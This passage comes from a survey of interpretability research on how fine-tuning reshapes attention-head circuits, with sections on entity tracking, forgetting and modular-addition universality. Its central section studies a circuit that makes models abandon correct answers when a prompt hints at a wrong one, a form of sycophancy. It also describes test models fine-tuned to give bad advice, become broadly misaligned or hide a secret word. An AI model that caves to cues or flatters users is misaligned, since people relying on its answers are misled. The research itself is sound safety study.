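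All 40 value fetchers carried the object, while 14 of the 20 position detectors and 5 of the 7 transmitters carried its position. The model therefore finds the object mainly by its place in the list, which fits Rai and colleagues' later finding that this place affects which circuit works. The role of the structure readers remained unclear, and they are named only for what they attend to.

### The same heads in three fine-tuned models

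Vicuna-7B is Llama-7B fine-tuned on users' conversations with a chatbot. Goat-7B and FLoat-7B were trained on the same arithmetic problems, Goat with LoRA (low-rank adaptation) and FLoat without it. LoRA trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

| Model | Accuracy of full model | Accuracy of 72-head circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
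| Vicuna-7B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Faithfulness here is the circuit's accuracy divided by the full model's. The circuit's accuracy is measured with all other heads mean-ablated and the MLP blocks intact. Random sets of the same number of heads scored at most 0.01. The circuit's heads kept their roles in all three models, and the value fetchers became better at retrieving the right object.

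Prakash and colleagues then searched for new circuits in Goat and FLoat. Each new circuit has 175 heads and roughly contains the old one, with 54 of the 72 original heads in the same group as before. This overlap is far greater than chance would produce. Each new circuit has 68 value fetchers, including 27 of the original 40, whereas a random set of 68 of Llama-7B's 1,024 heads would include only about three. Five of the other 13 original value fetchers appear in Goat's circuit as position transmitters, which may mean that their role changed or that the search was ambiguous.

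The researchers conclude that fine-tuning added heads to the circuit. Some of that growth comes from their choice of how many heads to start with, since path patching has no natural cut-off and they used 200 in the tuned models and 90 in Llama. When they ran Goat's circuit in the original Llama, it reached an accuracy of 0.77, well above the 0.66 of both Llama's own circuit and the full model. So many of the supposedly added heads could already help with the task before fine-tuning.

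Circuits can also shrink after fine-tuning. In tests on other tasks, *Circuit Condensation* (2026) applied the same search and stopping rule before and after ordinary LoRA training, and the circuits were about half as large afterwards.

### Cross-model activation patching

To find out which step had improved, Prakash and colleagues introduced cross-model activation patching. Ordinary activation patching uses two prompts in one model, while this method uses one prompt in two models:

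1. Run the tuned model on a prompt and store the outputs of one group of heads.
2. Run the original Llama on the same prompt, with the stored outputs in place of those heads' own.
3. Measure how much Llama's accuracy rises.

Copying the value fetchers' outputs from the tuned models into Llama raised its accuracy to the tuned models' full level. Copying the position transmitters' outputs also raised accuracy substantially, but by less. The original and tuned models must encode this information in similar ways, or Llama could not have used the copied outputs.

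Prakash and colleagues attribute the improvement to better position information and better retrieval. But the value fetchers are the last step of the circuit, so their outputs in the tuned model already reflect any improvement in earlier heads and MLP blocks. The experiment shows that the improvement passes through these heads, but not that training improved the heads themselves.

*Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) proposes a check for this problem. The check swaps the original model's late layers for the tuned model's and measures the effect twice, once with the tuned model's earlier layers and once with the original's. If the tuned late layers help much more with the tuned earlier layers, they depend on changes that tuning made there. In a maths-tuned model called OpenMath2, the late layers raised the target answer's advantage by more than three logits even with the original earlier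 layers. A comparable test on the boxes task would show whether Goat's value fetchers can do better with Llama's own position information.

### What the old circuit misses

Most of the 0.88 or 0.89 faithfulness reflects what Llama could already do. Arithmetic training raised accuracy by 16 points, from 0.66 to 0.82. The old circuit is 9 points less accurate than the tuned Goat model and 10 points less accurate than the tuned FLoat model, so it misses more than half of the improvement. The part it captures may come partly from the MLP blocks, which the test left intact.

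The old circuit does worst on what training changed, which is usually what interests a safety reader most. Vicuna's 0.97 is only weak evidence against this, because Vicuna is hardly better at the task than Llama and there was almost no improvement for the circuit to miss. Even if a circuit and a model are each right on two thirds of the prompts, they could fail on different ones, much as GPT-2's name circuit rarely reproduced the model's mistakes.

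The new circuits close the gap in accuracy, but they don't include every component that can do the task. When Prakash and colleagues removed the 68 value fetchers from FLoat's own circuit, the circuit's accuracy fell to 0.08, but the full model without the same heads still scored 0.51. Other heads evidently do part of the task or take over when the value fetchers are missing. Disabling the value fetchers would therefore be an unreliable way to stop this behaviour, even though the circuit has a faithfulness of 1.0.

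*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* describes a similar pattern after broad post-training. A circuit of 189 heads from the base version of Qwen3-4B still works in the chat version. In prompts that give labelled examples, the model's choice of label depends on the examples and on the ordinary meaning of the label words. Post-training made both influences about 2.5 times as strong. The 189 heads alone accounted for all of the examples' influence in the base model, but for 79% of it in the chat model. Heads outside the circuit also suppressed the influence of the words' ordinary meaning much more in the chat model. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) likewise describes post-training as tuning an existing mechanism, in this case for following cues in a prompt.

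An old circuit can also lose most of its importance. Li and Subramani measured how much OLMo-2-1B relied on its name-completion circuit. The score was 50–70% for most of pretraining but fell to 9–13% after a final training phase on about 51 billion tokens of curated text.

Prakash and colleagues suggest that because fine-tuning mainly enhances existing mechanisms, building base models carefully would greatly reduce the risk that fine-tuning introduces dangerous behaviour. Their evidence is too narrow for that conclusion, since it covers one harmless task that Llama could already do fairly well. A model could also combine existing mechanisms in a harmful way.

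### Training on tasks the model can't yet do

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* that earlier studies found little change because the models already did well on the chosen tasks. They used LoRA to train Pythia-1.4B on five kinds of maths problem it initially did badly on, such as addition, number sequences and least common multiples. They searched for a circuit with EAP-IG at each of several checkpoints and kept the top 5% of edges. Their change rate is the average number of nodes or edges that changed between checkpoints, divided by the number in the initial circuit.

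On the three tasks Wang and colleagues highlight, edges changed two to three times as much as nodes. New nodes appeared mostly in the middle and later layers, while the early layers changed little. They contrast this rewiring with Prakash and colleagues' account, in which the circuit mainly gains heads.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Prakash and colleagues compared sets of heads, so a head that began sending its output somewhere else would still have counted as the same head. Some of the edge changes are probably search noise, like that in Makou and colleagues' repeated searches. But noise alone would not explain why the changes became smaller as training went on, so the circuits probably did become more stable.

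Most of the circuits found before fine-tuning had a faithfulness above 80%, but the model usually gave wrong answers at that stage, so they are weak evidence of how it does the tasks after fine-tuning. Knowing where the circuits changed seems more useful. When Wang and colleagues gave more trainable parameters to the layers whose edges had changed most, performance was 2.46% higher on average than with standard LoRA.

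### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, and training reinforces those that earn a reward. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on science questions in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*. They found each circuit by learning which attention heads change the answer when their outputs are replaced with those from an altered prompt.

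At peak performance on the new task, the model trained with reinforcement learning kept about 68% of the original circuit's heads, compared with about 52% for the model trained with supervised fine-tuning, a difference of 15.8 percentage points. The supervised model learned faster but lost more of its earlier abilities.

These circuits are very large, which makes the overlap percentages less impressive. The original circuit has 297 heads, 51.6% of the model's total. The supervised model's circuit has about 265 heads and the reinforcement-learning model's has about 296, so random sets of those sizes would contain about 46% and 51% of the original circuit. The overlap after supervised fine-tuning is only slightly above chance, and about 5 points of the 15.8-point gap come from the difference in circuit size.

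Rojas Nunez and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to the model after supervised fine-tuning, so the two methods also had different starting points. They tested a single model and found its circuits using questions from the new task. The overlap is thus only indirect evidence about the mechanisms behind the abilities the supervised model lost.

The model trained with reinforcement learning kept more of the original circuit and more of its earlier abilities, but its outputs differed more from the original model's. If this holds elsewhere, people monitoring a model can't conclude from a small change in outputs alone that an old circuit finding still applies.

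### Predicting the circuit before training

If fine-tuning changes circuits in a regular way, it might be possible to predict the new circuit in advance. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, start with a very short trial run, using 1% of the training data and 1% of the usual learning rate. They then extrapolate from the small change in the weights. If θ stands for the original weights and Δθ for the change in the trial run, a component's predicted importance after full training is

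*E*(θ) + ½ [*S*(θ) + *S*(θ + *K*Δθ)] · *K*Δθ,

where *E* is its current importance, *S* is the rate at which that importance changes with the weights, and *K* is how many times further full training is expected to go. The average of the two rates accounts for the fact that the rate itself changes along the way. They repeat the calculation for ten values of *K* and average the results.

Chen, Zhu and Wang compared the predictions with the circuits of a fully fine-tuned Mistral-7B on four tasks, including name completion. The predicted 50 most important parts shared 28–36% with the actual top 50, versus 18–26% for the top 50 taken directly from the original model. The predictions still missed about two thirds of the parts, even though the researchers used the fully trained model to choose the range of *K*, which gave the predictions some advantage.

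The method is more useful for deciding which weights to train. On arithmetic, training only the 20% of weights with the highest predicted importance gave 98.8% accuracy. Training the 20% that were most important in the original model gave 55.8%, and training a random 20% gave 43.8%. A model's current circuit is evidently a poor guide to which weights to train for a task the model has yet to learn.

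### Behaviour can disappear before its mechanism

Fine-tuning can also stop a behaviour while leaving the internal mechanism behind it largely intact. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, studied this in transformers trained on an artificial grammar. They deleted half of the grammar's rules and fine-tuned the models on text that used only the remaining rules.

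The models soon stopped using the deleted rules to produce text. But they could still interpret those rules in a prompt, and their internal representations hardly changed until orders of magnitude later in training. The time until the behaviour disappeared was proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate, as one would expect if each update pushed the weights in the same direction. The time until the representations decayed was proportional to 1/η², which Luo and colleagues explain as a random walk, in which noisy updates slowly carry the weights away from where they started.

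The same order of events appeared in a small model trained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. French disappeared from its output well before the hundredth step, but its representations of French deteriorated only after that. The model recovered French immediately if training on it resumed before the deterioration, and much more slowly if training resumed afterwards. Tests on two code models with up to 1.5 billion parameters showed a similar separation only in some cases. None of the experiments used reinforcement learning.

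Luo and colleagues measured representations, not circuits, but their result shows a limitation of faithfulness tests. If safety training has suppressed a behaviour, the model scores near zero on it and an old circuit has almost nothing to reproduce, so a failed test would not show that the circuit is gone. Long fine-tuning could also degrade the mechanism described in an old study without any further visible change in the model's output.

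### Narrowly trained test models

Researchers often create test models by fine-tuning on a single topic or behaviour, then use them to study what fine-tuning does in general. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 such models, built on seven existing models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts or a secret word. Others had learned to give bad medical or financial advice and had become misaligned more generally. Fine-tuning can therefore introduce dangerous behaviour, whatever mechanisms it uses.

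They ran each fine-tuned model and its original on unrelated web text and averaged the difference between their activations over the first few tokens. When they converted these differences into words, up to 80% of the top words were relevant to the topic of the fine-tuning. An AI agent that had this information and could send the models five prompts identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. An agent that could only chat with the models did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 prompts.

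Broad chat training left little or no such trace. Mixing unrelated text into the narrow training data reduced the trace substantially, though the model sometimes learned the intended facts less well. Minder and colleagues suspect the trace comes from overfitting to the one theme all the training examples share. Consistent with this, removing the trace made the models worse at predicting their training data and, in two of three cases, better at predicting ordinary text.

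Narrowly trained models may therefore be poor stand-ins for commercial chat models, which are trained on far more varied data. This limits what the studies of maths and science training can show about ordinary post-training. Vicuna was the only broadly tuned model in Prakash and colleagues' comparison, and unlike the others, it hardly improved at the task.

### Training only the heads in a circuit

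If a circuit is where a model does a task, updating only the circuit's heads might adapt the model to new data for that task without disturbing its other abilities. Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026) tried this with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct in *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*. They found a circuit of about 63 of the model's 512 heads for judging sentiment in Indonesian, then trained those heads and the small normalisation layers on 25 to 100 examples from each of four related languages. For comparison, they trained the same number of random heads from outside the circuit.

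| Trained parts | Sentiment, new languages | Sentiment, Indonesian | Emotion | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8% | 73.5% | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Whole model | 55.3% | 62.4% | 6.1% | 12.2% |
| Circuit heads | 54.4% | 69.5% | 40.2% | 69.3% |
| Random other heads | 53.6% | 70.3% | 36.1% | 64.3% |

Training the circuit heads worked nearly as well in the new languages as training the whole model, and it avoided the collapse on the emotion and topic tests. But most of this benefit comes from training few heads, regardless of which ones. Random heads did almost as well, and in a 3-billion-parameter version of the model they matched the circuit heads on the new languages and did slightly better on topics.

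In the larger model, ablating the circuit lowered accuracy on Indonesian by 54%, while ablating the random heads lowered it by only 4%, so the random heads were not simply part of the circuit that the search had missed. Nur'aini and colleagues suggest that training can recruit heads that previously contributed little to the task. Freezing a known circuit during later training would therefore not guarantee that the behaviour stays the same.

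## A circuit for following misleading hints, traced through post-training

The fine-tuning studies so far mostly tested harmless skills, such as tracking objects in boxes. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin studied a failure that matters more for safety, in which a model gives up a correct answer because the prompt hints at a wrong one. They looked for the responsible attention heads in several model families. For two of these, Tulu-3 (built on Llama-3.1) and OLMo-2, they also compared successive public checkpoints from post-training.

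### Cues, caving and susceptibility

Suppose a user asks which gas plants absorb for photosynthesis, with carbon dioxide as option A and nitrogen as option B, and the model correctly answers A. The user then asks again and adds "I think the answer is B." That sentence is a cue, which is text that points to an option without giving real evidence for it. If the model switches to B, it caves. The caving rate is the share of questions on which the model caves, out of those it gets right without the cue.

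Susceptibility also counts smaller shifts. It is the rise in the probability of the cued wrong option:

Δ*p* = *p*(B with the cue) − *p*(B without the cue).

If the cue raises the probability of B from 0.05 to 0.35, susceptibility is 0.30, even if the model still answers A.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin also tested three other types of cue. The prompt may include an answer the model supposedly gave earlier, an irrelevant fact about the wrong option, or the same question already answered with the wrong letter. Of the four types, only the suggested answer involves a user's opinion, so only that one is sycophancy in the ordinary sense. Post-trained models followed all four types, at rates from 4% to 98%.

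### Eight heads for four types of cue

To find the heads, Gupta, Zhang and Jin used activation patching:

1. Collect questions on which the model caves, across all four types of cue.
2. Take each head in a band of middle layers in turn, and replace its output at the last token of the prompt with its output on the same prompt without the cue. Record how often the correct answer returns.
3. Patch the eight most effective heads together on other questions where the model caves.

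| Model | Answers restored by 8 heads | Answers restored by 16 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 94% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 85% | 96% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69% | 88% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 44% | 58% |

In the first three models, random sets of eight heads restored at most 8%. The Llama figure is slightly inflated because a fifth of its test cases were also used to select the heads. In Qwen-2.5-14B, the effect is spread over more heads, and even sixteen heads leave much of it unrestored.

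To check whether the eight heads were four unrelated pairs, one for each type of cue, the researchers selected heads using three types and tested them on the fourth. These heads still restored 81–98% of the answers in Llama and 60–75% in Gemma-2-9B.

The heads' roles are less clear. The researchers call a head a reader if it attends mainly to the letter of the cued option, and a writer if patching it restores many answers while its attention is mostly elsewhere. But the readers also attend to a letter when the model is about to choose it for another reason. On questions without a cue, they did so in 22–47% of cases where the model picked that letter. Patching the readers alone also had little effect in most models. The researchers tested the path from readers to writers only in Gemma-2-2B, where the writers also passed on the effects of random nearby heads.

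Two other groups found related heads. Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, studied passages that argue for a wrong answer. Their most important head in Llama-3-8B, head 17.24, has the same index as the main writer in Llama-3.1-8B, and the main heads in OLMo-2-7B match too. They found that these heads copy whichever option they attend to, so a persuasive passage can change the answer just by redirecting the heads' attention.

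Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, distinguished two stages in Llama-3.1-8B. Heads before layer 17 bring in the user's opinion, and heads from layer 17 onwards retrieve an answer, whether or not the user has stated an opinion. Head 17.24 is in layer 17, where the second stage begins. The cue circuit may therefore be partly a general mechanism for choosing an option, as Gupta, Zhang and Jin acknowledge. If so, it would not be surprising to find the circuit in a model before post-training.

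### How prompt format distorts comparisons with base models

A base model is a model after pretraining and before post-training. Chat models read prompts in a chat template, which marks the user's and the assistant's turns with special tokens. Giving a base model the same template keeps the prompt fixed, but the model can barely handle the format. In four of the six base models, accuracy without a cue was 11–16% in chat format, so these models had few correct answers that a misleading cue could change.

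Gupta, Zhang and Jin therefore compared each base model with its aligned (post-trained) version in both formats, using only questions that both models answered correctly without the cue.

| Model | Plain text: base | Plain text: aligned | Chat: base | Chat: aligned | Questions compared in chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 70% | 62% | 0% | 62% | 37 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 71% | 25% | 2% | 37% | 51 |
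| Llama-3.1-8B | 75% | 58% | 0% | 48% | 40 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 51% | 19% | 46% | 14% | 207 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 25% | 8% | 20% | 15% | 88 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 33% | 43% | 19% | 77% | 31 |

In chat format, post-training seems to make Llama follow misleading hints more often, raising the rate from 0% to 48%. In plain text, which both the base and post-trained versions can process, it lowers the rate from 75% to 58%. Post-training significantly reduced the plain-text rate in four of the six models. Only OLMo-2 followed the hints more often afterwards, and that increase was not significant when scored on the model's generated text instead of the probabilities of the answer letters.

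This probably explains a conflicting result from three months earlier. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, gave base and aligned models identical prompts and concluded that post-training largely shapes the tendency to cave. The Llama base model caved 11 times and its aligned version about 5,950 times. The only base model that caved more often than its aligned version was Qwen-2.5-7B, which is also the base model that handles chat format best.

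### Do the heads predate post-training?

Base models cave at high rates in plain text, so they already follow cues, but they may use different heads to do it. To test the heads, Gupta, Zhang and Jin copied the base model's query and output weights for six reader and writer heads into Tulu-3's supervised fine-tuned model. These weights influence where a head attends and what it passes on. The caving rate barely changed, going from 80% to 81–82%. Copying early layers from the fine-tuned model into the base model did raise caving, so the method can detect a difference. Post-training therefore did not put the tendency to cave into these particular weights, though it may have changed what the heads receive from earlier layers.

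The most direct evidence comes from an experiment that left the Llama base model's weights unchanged. When the researchers began its prompt with eight ordinary dialogue turns unrelated to the question, the model started following misleading hints in chat format. Patching three reader heads and three writer heads from the aligned model's circuit then restored 53% of the answers, compared with an average of 2% for random heads. Patching the writer heads alone restored 48%.

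Chen and colleagues also found substantial overlap between the Llama base and aligned models, which shared seven of their ten strongest early heads and nine of their ten strongest late heads. The early heads' effect more than doubled after post-training, while the late heads' effect stayed almost exactly the same. However, the base model was tested on plain text and the aligned model on chat-formatted text, so format may account for part of the increase.

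Finding the same heads is consistent with Prakash and colleagues' results on entity tracking. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (Gupta and Gupta, 2026) reports a similar pattern when models are trained to follow supplied evidence. But the pattern isn't a general rule. *Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports large changes in circuits, especially in attention, when two models were fine-tuned directly on various tasks, even tasks they already did well.

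### What 200 ordinary examples can do

Gupta, Zhang and Jin next asked how much training it takes for a base model to start caving in chat format. They fine-tuned the Llama base model on about 200 generic assistant examples, none of which contained a cue. Because the base model answers too few questions correctly to use the usual caving rate, they measured how often the model chose the wrong option across all cued prompts. That share rose from about 20% to 86–94%. The full supervised fine-tuned model, trained on 939,000 examples, reached 80%.

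The eight heads from Llama's own aligned version restored 54–73% of the answers these lightly tuned models gave up, compared with at most 3% for random heads. Training on 200 coding examples also raised caving to about the full model's level, and the same heads restored 37–58% of the answers lost. So a model can start following misleading cues in a new format without any training that rewards agreement.

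The researchers describe this as activating the heads. Part of the effect may be that the model learns to answer questions in chat format, and its existing tendency to follow cues comes with that ability. The dialogue-turn experiment has the same problem, because the extra turns raised accuracy as well as caving. To reduce this problem, the researchers compared the turns with the same text written without user and assistant roles, using 41 questions that the model answered correctly either way. The model caved on 19 of them with roles and none without. This is good evidence that the chat structure matters, although the researchers chose the comparison after the fact and the 41 items come from only 11 distinct questions.

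### The final reinforcement learning stage

Tulu-3 and OLMo-2 both go through supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. The last stage is reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards the model for answers that a program verifies as correct.

Between DPO and the final checkpoint, susceptibility rose in 12 of 13 tests, and 11 of the rises were significant after correction for multiple testing. The rises ranged from 0.009 to 0.116, and most were modest. The 13 tests come from only five pairs of checkpoints in two pipelines, so they are not fully independent. Lower confidence is unlikely to explain the rises, because the models did not become reliably less confident on questions without cues.

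The exception was Tulu-3-70B, where susceptibility did not change. The relative change in its weights during the RL stage was about 45 times smaller than in the 8B model, so this result is weak evidence about how a full-strength RL stage would affect a 70B model.

To find out what had changed inside the smaller models, the researchers swapped attention patterns between checkpoints. An attention pattern records how much each token position attends to every earlier one. The swap works as follows:

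1. Run the DPO and RL checkpoints on the same prompt and store their attention patterns.
2. Run the DPO checkpoint again with the RL checkpoint's patterns in the six layers just below the first reader head. Everything else uses the DPO checkpoint's own weights.
3. Measure susceptibility, then repeat the swap in the other direction.

If *S* is susceptibility, the share of the difference that the swap moves is

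*M* = (*S*(DPO with RL attention) − *S*(DPO)) / (*S*(RL) − *S*(DPO)).

Suppose susceptibility is 0.40 after DPO and 0.46 after RL. If the swap raises the DPO checkpoint's susceptibility to 0.44, then *M* = 0.04/0.06, or 0.67. For suggested answers, the measured values of *M* were 0.72 and 0.73 in Tulu-3-8B (one for each direction) and 0.61 and 0.62 in OLMo-2-7B. Answers to questions without cues stayed correct.

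This is stronger evidence than a correlation between attention and caving, because the swap changes behaviour in both directions. It still doesn't show that training changed the weights in those six layers. Their attention depends on the outputs of earlier layers, just as the outputs of Prakash and colleagues' value fetchers reflected improvements earlier in the network.

Swaps can also work outside the six layers. The researchers had decided in advance that swapping these layers must move more than twice as much of the difference as swapping any control set. In Tulu the layers failed this test, because random sets that included layer 17, which contains the main writer, moved 63–74%. The researchers then drew 20 new random sets per pipeline that avoided the readers, the main writer and the six layers. None moved as much as 30% in either direction. The later controls are convincing evidence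 for this region of the network, but the researchers designed them after seeing the first failure and ran them on the same questions.

The individual readers play a much weaker role. Scaling the three readers' attention to the cue to match the other checkpoint closed about 36% of the difference between checkpoints in OLMo and none of it in Tulu. The results therefore failed another of the 13 preset rules.

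A researcher who found the circuit in the DPO checkpoint could still find it after RL, but would underestimate how strongly a cue affects the answer. That strength also depends on the training recipe. Meta's chat model, trained from the same Llama base as Tulu-3-8B, has a susceptibility 0.15 to 0.16 lower than Tulu's final checkpoint. The heads are a reasonable place to look in a new version, but researchers would still need to measure which formats trigger them and how much they change the answer.

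### Beyond multiple choice

The circuit matters much less when a model writes a free-form answer. On open trivia questions where the user states a wrong belief, patching the circuit restored 15.6% of the answers in Gemma-2-2B, compared with 1.3–7.1% for random heads. In Llama, it restored 4 of 56 answers, one more than the best random set of heads.

Chen and colleagues got a more encouraging result on trivia questions, where eight of their ten strongest early heads from multiple choice were again among the ten strongest. The results may differ because Chen and colleagues looked specifically for heads that bring in an opinion, while many heads in the other circuit may help select a letter, which a free-form answer doesn't need. They also measured shifts in the model's preference, which are easier to produce than a changed answer.

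Gupta, Zhang and Jin's attention heads transferred less well to a challenge that names no alternative, such as "Are you sure?" Only four of the top ten heads remained the same, and some of the others seemed to suppress the original answer instead of promoting a new one. Patching their circuit after such a challenge restored 75% of the answers in Gemma-2-2B but only 44% in Llama, below the 50% target they had set in advance.

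### Training a model to ignore cues

Developers can also train models directly to resist misleading cues. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) tested four methods that train a model to answer the same way with and without a cue. All four made Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B follow wrong suggested answers less often. But patching the circuit still corrected 60–91% of the errors that cues continued to cause, while patching random heads corrected at most 12%. This result covers only the errors that training failed to remove, so it doesn't show whether the circuit remains active on questions where training worked.

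The position of the cue made a large difference. Every cue in training came before the question, and when the researchers moved the cue to the end of the prompt, two of the methods removed less than a tenth of the caving in either model. A developer who tested only the trained position could easily think the problem was solved.

The training also made correct cues less effective, by about as much as wrong ones. Reducing the model's attention to the cue has the same drawback. In Gemma-2-2B, cutting that attention to a tenth removed 75% of the caving that a wrong cue added, but also 76% of the accuracy that a correct cue added. The circuit evidently helps the model use both kinds of hint, so removing it would not teach the model to tell them apart.

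A model's behaviour can also improve greatly between releases while measurements of its heads change little. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, compared two versions of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama with the same base weights and different post-training. Sycophantic agreement fell from 39% to 3.5%. In the older version, 57 of the 72 heads that responded most strongly to a user's false claim were also among the top 72 for judging isolated statements, compared with 51 in the newer version. Pandey concludes that post-training masked the circuit without removing it. The counts alone don't establish this, because each compares two tasks within one version rather than tracking individual heads across versions.

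## Whether separately trained and larger models share circuits

A fine-tuned model starts from the original's weights, so it isn't surprising that many of the same heads still matter. Two models trained separately share no weights, so a circuit found in one carries over to the other only if different training runs tend to produce the same solution.

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks," which they called the universality hypothesis. They had found curve-detecting neurons in four different image-recognition networks, along with neurons that respond where fine texture meets coarse texture, but they called this evidence anecdotal. They also warned that correlated activity isn't enough to show that two neurons detect the same feature, since a fur detector and a dog detector respond to many of the same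 pictures. A proper test would identify the same features in several models and show that similar weights connect them.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, later separated two versions of the hypothesis. Strong universality means models trained in similar ways end up with the same features and circuits. Weak universality means they follow common principles but each implements them somewhat arbitrarily. If the strong version is true, researchers can apply what they find in one model to others like it. If only the weak version is true, they know what kind of circuit to look for but still have to examine each model.

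### Addition on a circle

The hypothesis is easiest to test on a task simple enough for researchers to work out a network's whole algorithm. The usual choice is modular addition, where you add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by a fixed number *P*. Hours on a clock work this way with *P* = 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with *P* = 113 on 30% of all possible pairs. The network first memorised those pairs, and only after about 10,000 passes through the data did it get the others right. By then it was using this algorithm:

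1. Place each number on a circle. The number *a* goes at the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/*P* and *k* is a whole number called the frequency. The network stores the point as cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*).
2. Combine the two numbers with trigonometric identities such as cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*). The attention heads and the MLP block do this.
3. Score each possible answer *c* by cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer.
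4. Do the same at several frequencies and add up the scores.

Step 4 matters because a single frequency barely separates some wrong answers from the right one. With *k* = 1, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is off by one scores 0.998. The network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weight on all five, the right answer scores 5 and an answer that is off by one scores about −2.

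The evidence for this account is unusually strong. The predicted formula explains 95% of the variance in the network's logits. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

### The same algorithm with different parts

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda extended the algorithm to other groups. A group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. A representation ρ assigns a matrix to each operation so that multiplying the matrices of two operations gives the matrix of the combined operation. In modular addition, the matrices are rotations, and each frequency gives a different representation.

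In the general algorithm, the network looks up ρ(*a*) and ρ(*b*) and multiplies them to get ρ(*ab*). It then scores each candidate *c* by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(*ab*)ρ(*c*<sup>−1</sup>), which is largest when *c* = *ab*. A group has several basic representations, and a network can use any selection of them.

Chughtai and colleagues trained MLPs and transformers on seven groups, with four random seeds each, and concluded that all of them used this algorithm. But the representations they learned varied, even between networks that differed only in their random seed. Of 50 such networks that learned to combine rearrangements of five objects, most learned two representations and some learned more. Simpler representations were more common, but the researchers could not predict from simplicity alone which ones a network would learn. They took these results as evidence for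 weak universality and against strong universality.

Even the weak claim depends on describing the algorithm correctly. Stander and colleagues (2024) studied the same task and architecture and argued that the networks instead work with cosets, which are equal-sized classes of a group's elements, such as the sets {0, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 5} in addition modulo 6. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both earlier accounts had missed. The networks learn a small set of vectors, and the matrices of the representation only reorder these vectors.

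To compare the accounts, they used each explanation to build a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy for a network faster than testing every input. The program based on their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks trained on rearrangements of five objects. The earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantee. The remaining networks may still work the same way, because a guarantee can also be low when the proof underestimates a network's accuracy.

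### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) reported that transformers can solve modular addition in more than one way. They trained transformers on addition modulo *P* = 59 and varied the attention rate, which sets how much attention can depend on the input. The rate is 1 for an ordinary transformer and 0 for one whose attention is the same on every input.

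Zhong and colleagues named Nanda and colleagues' algorithm the clock because it represents numbers as points on a circle and adds their angles. To do this, it has to multiply the coordinates of one number by those of the other, which attention makes possible. Networks with fixed attention learned what Zhong and colleagues call the pizza algorithm, which averages the two points to get a midpoint inside the circle. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is on. This requires only absolute values, which an MLP block computes easily.

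The two algorithms score a candidate *c* differently:

- Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))
- Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| · cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. On a 12-hour clock, it is 0.87 for 3 and 5. It is 0 for opposite numbers, such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8, so the network can't distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8 using that circle alone. Pizza networks compensate by using several frequencies, each with its own circle, because numbers that are opposite on one circle usually aren't on another. One such network got 32.8% of sums right when Zhong and colleagues left it only one circle, and 91.4% when they left it three.

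As the attention rate rose, networks switched fairly sharply from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm, and wider networks switched at a higher attention rate. Some networks may combine the two. But these algorithms account for only some of the networks. By a strict criterion, 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, as did 6–12% of those with two to four layers. Zhong and colleagues left the non-circular solutions largely unexplained.

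### Are they really different?

Two later studies with some of the same authors argue that the disagreement comes from looking at networks in too much detail. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, describe the clock and the pizza as two implementations of an approximate Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem can be used to recover a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

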